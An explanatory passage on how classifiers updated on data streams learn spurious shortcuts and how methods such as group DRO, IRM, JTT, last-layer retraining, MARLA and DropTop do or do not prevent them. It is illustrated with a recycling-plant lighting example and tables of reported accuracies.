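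The correction did little harm to networks without the shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same updates to them, none lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

A second experiment also showed that the choice of new data matters more than the amount. A simulated discovery system had searched for the best material and wrongly ranked a broad, easily found region above a narrower, better one. Adding up to ten random measurements did not correct the ranking in any of 19 runs. Adding one measurement near the better region corrected it in 13 runs, and adding five there corrected it in all 19. Here too, the researchers already knew where the error was.

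### Randomising the perturbation

Adding counterexamples corrects a shortcut that has already formed, while randomising the perturbation can prevent one by making the perturbation independent of the label in every window. The bottle plant could switch the lamp on and off at random, or use software to show each picture in both white and yellow light. The software method works even in a small window, where random switching could leave the tint and the material linked by chance.

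The experiment by Clark and colleagues shows the benefit. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100, averaged over 25 training runs:

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks that saw the watermark equally often on both animals did about equally well on every test. They also handled watermarks better than networks that had never seen one. However, they scored 3.6 points lower on the data where the watermark was informative, which a company that judged its model on recent data would see as a loss.

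Randomisation fails if it leaves part of the spurious link intact. Dusk also brings headlights and long shadows, so a classifier could use those when the tint stops being informative. Editing the pictures can also create a new cue. If the plant used software to add yellow light only to pictures of plastic, traces of the software would predict plastic, and the model could learn to tell real yellow light from artificial. To avoid this, the plant would have to run every picture through the same software.

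The plant could instead wait until morning to sort some of the bars' glass and until evening to sort some of the households' plastic. This would weaken the link between the material and everything that changes with the time of day, including features nobody had noticed. Waiting takes storage space, and it isn't possible when the inputs need an immediate answer, as patients in an emergency ward do.

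### Replaying older data

Replay can provide counterexamples only if the older data contain them, and pictures from before a change in the environment often don't.

Suppose in September the plant replays one August picture for every new one. The August pictures were all taken under white light and show equal numbers of glass and plastic bottles. In the mixed data, 35% of the bottles under white light are glass, so white light lowers the log-odds of glass by only 0.62. The base counts for 2.20, so it now determines the answer under white light. But 95% of the bottles under yellow light are still glass, and the tint's 2.94 still outweighs the base. No matter how many August pictures the plant replays, the model will keep putting every plastic bottle under the yellow lamp in the wrong bin.

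Replay can also preserve an old shortcut. Gu and Shi suggest that this could happen if the stored examples mostly contain the cue, though they didn't test it. In December, 30% of the bottles under yellow light are glass. Suppose the plant mixes the December pictures with stored autumn ones, where the figure is 95%. The best rule then follows the tint unless December pictures make up more than one thirteenth of the yellow ones, in which case it follows the base.

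Replay has had mixed results in experiments. It reduced reliance on colour in Lee and colleagues' ten-task sequence, but replaying 100 stored pictures barely helped in Busch and colleagues' experiment. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows in theory that even replaying all earlier data doesn't always prevent forgetting, and that the order of the tasks matters. Standard comparisons of replay methods may not help developers choose one for correcting shortcuts, since *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the usual tests don't measure reliance on spurious correlations.

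If the plant's staff know about the lamp, they can store counterexamples, which are pictures of plastic bottles under yellow light. A September day with 1,000 pictures contains about 475 glass bottles and 25 plastic ones under yellow light. Replaying 28 pictures of plastic bottles from earlier evenings, which the staff could collect in two days, would bring the share of glass just below 90%, and the best rule for yellow light would then follow the base. A large network might still memorise those few pictures and keep the shortcut for new ones, so the staff would have to test the updated model on pictures of plastic bottles under yellow light that it had not trained on.

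## Do robust training methods prevent shortcuts?

Robust training methods can greatly weaken a shortcut if the training data include some examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Some methods change the training objective, while others limit how much an update can change the model. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on fixed datasets. Of the methods described here, only DropTop was designed for a data stream and tested on one.

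### Group distributionally robust optimisation

ERM lowers the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and each group is a combination of label and spurious feature.

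In the noisy bottle example, the best ERM rule follows the tint and gets every counterexample wrong. Group DRO follows the base instead, which is right 90% of the time in every group. It gives the tint no weight because any weight would raise the loss in groups where the tint is misleading. As long as the link between tint and label lasts, Group DRO's overall accuracy is 90%, compared with 95% for ERM.

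Group DRO requires a label for the spurious feature on every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that, even with these labels, it did little for large networks trained in the usual way. Such networks fit every training example almost perfectly, so even the highest group loss is close to zero and group DRO has little to reduce. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

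Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The best ERM results were 60.0%, 41.1% and 66.0%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than that of ERM stopped early. Early stopping didn't help ERM, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then only 6.7%. This suggests that keeping online updates short may not prevent shortcuts if they use the ordinary loss.

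Models can still generalize poorly on small groups. With the strong penalty on large weights that made group DRO effective, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training gives small groups more weight. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) instead trains the feature layers and the final classifier on separate parts of the data.

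### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments and looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a part $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e(\Phi, w)$ for the model's average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

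$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(\Phi, w), \qquad \text{provided that } R_e(\Phi, w) = \min_{v} R_e(\Phi, v) \text{ in every environment } e.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be optimal in every environment. In ColoredMNIST, the best weight for colour in the log-odds is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ in the training environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ in the one where it matches 90% of the time, so no single classifier based on colour meets the constraint. The best weight for the digit's shape is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ in both.

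On this dataset, IRM raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% and lowered accuracy in the training environments from 87.4% to 70.8%.

The exact problem is hard to solve because each candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in every environment, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls it generally infeasible. Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation that fixes the classifier and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to it. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the main guarantee covers linear models under conditions on the data and the environments. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise assumes the environments are diverse enough.

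The bottle plant could treat each month as an environment. But if the tint matched the material 95% of the time in both October and November, the tint's best weight would be 2.94 in both months, and IRM would treat it as a stable feature. IRM could reject the tint only after the link between tint and material had changed.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for counterexamples without group labels on the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a model with ERM for a limited number of steps and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model with more weight on those examples:

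$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \lambda > 1.$$

In the noisy bottle example with 1,000 pictures, a first model that follows the tint gets only the 50 counterexamples wrong. Counting each of them three times lowers the tint's match rate from 95% to 86% (950 out of 1,100). This is below the base's 90%, so the second model follows the base.

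The same procedure can create a shortcut when the first model has none. Suppose the tint matches the label only 85% of the time, so the first model relies on the base. It misclassifies the 100 pictures in which the base is misleading. Counting those pictures three times lowers the base's match rate to 75%, so the second model relies on the tint.

A small validation set with group labels guards against this because developers can use it to choose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy, which may be $\lambda = 1$ (ordinary training). Liu and colleagues found these labels essential. With them, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ERM on four datasets, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

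### When the cue and the label coincide perfectly

Suppose every glass bottle in the window is yellow and every plastic one is white. With labels and tints written as $\pm 1$, a model that outputs $k$ times the tint has the same loss on every picture:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-k}\right).$$

As $k$ grows, this loss approaches zero on the whole window and on any part of it. None of the three objectives can then rule out the shortcut:

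- **Group DRO** has no examples in the two groups that would expose it, and the loss in the other two approaches zero.
- **IRM** can divide the window into any number of environments, but the tint predicts the label perfectly in each, so the same classifier works in all of them.
- **JTT** finds no errors once the first model has learned the tint. If it stops the first model earlier, it may find some errors, but none of them are counterexamples.

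The model may still happen to learn the core feature, but these objectives don't favour it. Only information from outside the window can favour it, such as older pictures, deliberately altered pictures or knowledge already in the model's weights.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), trains a network with ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and refits that layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. DFR relies on what the network has already learned, so it works if the frozen layers represent the core feature and the last layer merely gives it too little weight.

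To test this, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds. They then measured its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background:

| Training birds on the matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network could still recognise birds with the background removed, even when training included no counterexamples. Some of this ability may have come from pretraining, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple top half predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still recover the core feature well when the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed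 a car or truck. In the XOR model, too, a strong shortcut can stop the network from learning the core feature, which would leave a new last layer with little to use.

DFR takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for networks trained on ImageNet. Its main requirement is a balanced set, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as a small dataset unaffected by spurious features. If the window contains no counterexamples, this set has to come from elsewhere. Retraining only the last layer may also not be enough. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important information before it reaches that layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers.

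Freezing the earlier layers isn't enough without balanced data. If the plant retrained only the last layer on September's pictures, and the frozen features included the tint, that layer would give the tint the same large weight as before. Hammoud and colleagues' OverAdapt trained only the last layer and still learned to exploit the order of the labels.

A related approach trains the last layer first and the other layers afterwards. A new last layer starts with random weights, and the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is proportional to both those weights and the model's error. Training all layers at once can therefore disturb useful features before the last layer has learned anything. Training the last layer first reduces the error, which shrinks the gradient and protects the features. But if the last layer has learned to use the tint, later updates will strengthen the features that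 represent it.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence. It compares two versions of one large pretrained network, one with only its last layer trained on ImageNet and the other fully fine-tuned. Moving from photographs to drawings and other artistic renditions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points for the last-layer version and 29.6 for the fully fine-tuned one. Mismatched backgrounds lowered it by 10.4 and 4.4 points, respectively. Training only the last layer preserved some useful features but increased reliance on the background compared with full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of training in sequence.

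### Averaging old and new weights

After an update, a developer can move the weights only part of the way from their old values to their new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the plant's August model gives the base a weight of 2.20 and the tint a weight of 0. The best rule for a September day adds a weight of 2.94 for the tint. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tint's weight is 1.47, which is less than the base's 2.20, so the model still follows the base.

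Repeating this every night only delays the shortcut. If each night's new weights are the best ones for that day, the tint's weight after $n$ nights is $2.94\,(1-(1-\alpha)^n)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it first exceeds the base's on the fourteenth night. The link would therefore do little harm if it lasted a week, but would still become a shortcut if it lasted a month.

Averaging also slows the correction. In December, yellow light should lower the log-odds of glass by 0.85. If the shortcut is fully established by then, a single update with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the tint's weight only from 2.94 to 2.57, and the model needs three nights to return to the base.

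Limiting how much a model changes during adaptation protects the core feature if the old model relied on it and the misleading correlation is new and brief, but it also preserves any shortcut the old model had already learned. Lee and colleagues found that continual learning methods that protected old knowledge also carried old shortcuts into later tasks.

There is little direct evidence on whether weight averaging prevents shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks. In ImageNet, a watermark often appears on pictures of cartons. Adding the watermark to test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 34 points for an ordinary network and by 16 and 24 points for two soups, so the soups relied on it less. But mismatched backgrounds lowered the soups' accuracy by 7.2 and 7.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary network. The soups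 were pretrained on far more data, so these differences can't be attributed to averaging.

### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update can change a layer's output in only a few independent directions. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, choose those directions from the model's errors. Their method, MARLA, which they published in February 2026, starts with an ERM model and a held-out set that has labels but no group labels. It gives each held-out example a weight that rises as the probability $p_i$ of its correct label falls:

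$$\mu_i \propto e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}.$$

With $\gamma = 5$, an example whose correct label has a probability of 5% counts about 90 times as much as one at 95%. MARLA then finds the $k$ directions in which the features $z$ of the weighted examples vary most. With these directions as the columns of $V_k$, it adds a correction to the original class scores $f(x)$:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

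Training changes only the small matrix $A$, so the correction can use only those $k$ directions.

Without group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Restricting changes to the last layer helped: when Gourabathina and colleagues allowed the whole layer to change, worst-group accuracy was only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert.

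The restriction can also be too tight. In a synthetic test where each of several small groups needed its own direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only once $k$ reached the number of groups. Choosing directions by unweighted variance didn't help at any rank.

MARLA can correct only failures that appear in the held-out set. If that set came from a September day without counterexamples, a model that relied on the tint would make no errors for MARLA to correct. MARLA also can't restore a core feature that the frozen layers don't represent. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest using the method to update hospital models with new patients, but they didn't test it on a stream.

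### FiLoRA

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a low-rank addition to it. FiLoRA, which Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, introduced in February 2026, divides that addition into groups for different kinds of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance and background. A written instruction $I$ sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group $j$:

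$$W' = W + \sum_j g_j(I)\,\Delta W_j.$$

The instruction "ignore the background" should nearly close the background group's gate.

Chung and colleagues teach the model what the gates mean by changing some training labels. When an instruction emphasises a spurious feature, they replace the correct label with the one that feature suggests. FiLoRA therefore needs a list of the relevant features and an extra set of labels for the spurious ones.

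The researchers measured how sensitive predictions were to small changes in each gate. With instructions that emphasised core features, predictions were 2.59 times as sensitive to the core gates as to the spurious ones. The ratio was 1.14 for neutral instructions and 0.45 for instructions to ignore the core features. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 2.47 for groups based on meaning and 1.08 for groups assigned at random.

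These ratios show that instructions can control the added weights, but the model may still use a spurious feature through its frozen weights. The experiments covered film genres, emotions in speech and image captions, all on fixed datasets. At the bottle plant, someone would have to notice the lamp before they could write an instruction about it.

### DropTop

Kim and colleagues designed DropTop for online continual learning, in which each picture arrives once and only a small memory of old pictures is available. DropTop doesn't need to know the spurious feature. It assumes that shortcuts are easy to learn and therefore produce unusually strong activations, and it suppresses the strongest ones during training:

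1. It multiplies the activations of the first layer by those of the last layer, enlarged to the same size, and averages over channels. The result is a map of how strongly the network responds to each part of the picture.
2. It sets the first layer's activations to zero in the top $\kappa$% of positions, so the later layers have to use the rest of the picture.
3. It alternates between a slightly higher and a slightly lower $\kappa$ for each class and records how much the loss on stored pictures falls under each. If a statistical test finds a clear difference, it keeps the better value.

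At test time, the network uses the whole picture.

Kim and colleagues added DropTop to seven existing methods. Accuracy on pictures without backgrounds rose by up to 10.4% in relative terms (from 32.1% to 35.4%). Forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, fell by up to 63.2% (from 9.9 to 3.7 points) with a pretrained vision transformer, but in one case it rose from 45.0 to 47.8 points.

Dropping the strongest activations worked better than dropping random ones. On three ordinary datasets, five of the methods averaged 39.8% accuracy without DropTop, 39.9% when Kim and colleagues dropped random positions, and 41.7% with the full method.

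DropTop would probably not help with the yellow lamp, because it removes parts of a picture and the tint covers all of it. It may also adjust $\kappa$ in the wrong direction. If a shortcut fits all the stored pictures, removing it may make the loss fall more slowly, and DropTop would then lower $\kappa$ and leave more of the shortcut in place.

### Large learning rates

Developers often lower the learning rate, the size of each training step, to limit how much a model changes. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates reduced reliance on spurious features. This held across several network types and datasets, including ColoredMNIST-style digits, CelebA and Waterbirds, until the rate became so high that training failed. High learning rates combined robustness with other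 desired properties, such as compressibility, at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum and weight penalties did.

They attribute this to confident mistakes. Networks learn the simple spurious feature first, and large steps quickly make their outputs more extreme. Suppose 5% of the pictures are counterexamples and the network follows the shortcut on every picture. If its log-odds are 2 in either direction, the counterexamples account for 47% of the total loss. If its log-odds are 6, they account for 99%, and further training mostly corrects those mistakes. In the experiments, the counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with accuracy on data without the spurious link.

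This mechanism works only if the data include counterexamples and training lasts long enough for the network to learn from them. Barsbey and colleagues usually trained until the network classified every training example correctly. In a short update on a window without counterexamples, a higher learning rate would teach the shortcut faster. Whether a higher or lower learning rate is safer may therefore depend on what the window contains. They didn't test online updates.

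### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The main criticism of robust training is that most experiments contain only one known shortcut. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time.

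The table gives accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set, and how many percentage points accuracy falls when the background, the object or both are unusual for that type of car.

| Method | Training labels for | Accuracy | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
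| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | none | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | none | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO roughly doubled reliance on the other. DFR also increased it, but by less. JTT's result depended on when the first model stopped training. After one epoch, the first model relied mainly on the background, so its errors were mostly cars in unusual places. Since 95% of those pictures still showed the usual object, giving them more weight encouraged reliance on the object as well as the car. After two epochs, the first model relied more on the object, and the effect reversed.

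Still, every method in the table did better than ERM when both features were unusual, so a stronger second shortcut doesn't mean the method made the model worse in every respect.

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each way of altering the pictures, such as swapping the background, and uses another classifier to weight the layers. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points in the three cases. The method doesn't need the shortcuts in each picture to be labelled, but developers must know every shortcut and be able to alter it.

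In 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any division of the data into at least two groups contains some group whose omission from group DRO leaves two possibilities. Either ERM solves the remaining problem equally well, or group DRO has a solution that does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show that every omission does harm.

Their experiments were more encouraging for group DRO. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain identities are a spurious sign of toxicity, the researchers gave it labels for one identity at a time. Its worst-group accuracy over all identities was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ERM. Incomplete labels did seem to harm IRM on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. When the researchers knew only the patients' ages, IRM scored 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for ERM. But Mixup, which blends training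 examples and doesn't use group labels in training, also scored only 52.3%, so how the researchers tuned the methods may explain part of the drop.

Another response is to search for several shortcuts at once. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for feature directions shared by pictures of different classes that the model assigns to the same class, then retrains the last layer so that these directions alone no longer predict the label. On CheXpert, which has six spurious attributes, six directions worked best. The method depends on the model's mistakes, so it barely helped on Waterbirds when it used the training pictures, most of which the model already classified correctly.

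### How the methods compare

Zheng and colleagues (2025) and Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) both compared methods without group labels. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy from the 2025 comparison, followed by the 2026 figure. The last column shows each team's own method, which is ShortcutProbe for 2025 and MARLA for 2026.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | DFR | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% / 69.1% | 86.7% / 71.2% | 90.3% / 89.0% | 90.8% / 90.1% |
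| CelebA | 45.6% / 57.6% | 40.6% / 48.3% | 72.2% / 73.7% | 83.4% / 82.8% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% / 41.7% | 60.4% / 60.4% | 72.7% / 75.8% | 75.0% / 75.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% / 66.4% | 71.6% / 65.1% | 72.6% / 63.8% | 74.3% / 69.7% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% / 63.2% | 68.3% / 51.0% | 76.6% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 71.6% |

On the three image datasets, methods that corrected the last layer using held-out data clearly did better than JTT. The results for text are less consistent. DFR scored well above ERM on MultiNLI in one comparison and slightly below it in the other. ShortcutProbe and MARLA can't be ranked against each other, because even the ERM scores differ by up to 20 points between the two studies. Each team also tested its own method, which usually scored highest.

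The ranking changes when developers have group labels for tuning. In the 2026 comparison, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with these labels and 48.3% without them, although the higher figure comes from an earlier paper and the lower one from a new implementation. GIC, which infers the groups by comparing datasets, was the best method on CelebA when labels were available, at 89.4%, ahead of MARLA's 85.0%.

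None of these scores come from online use. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used streams, but those experiments tested continual-learning methods with and without DropTop and did not compare DropTop with group DRO, JTT or DFR. Their streams also introduced new object classes, whereas the bottle plant always sorts the same two materials and only the lighting changes.
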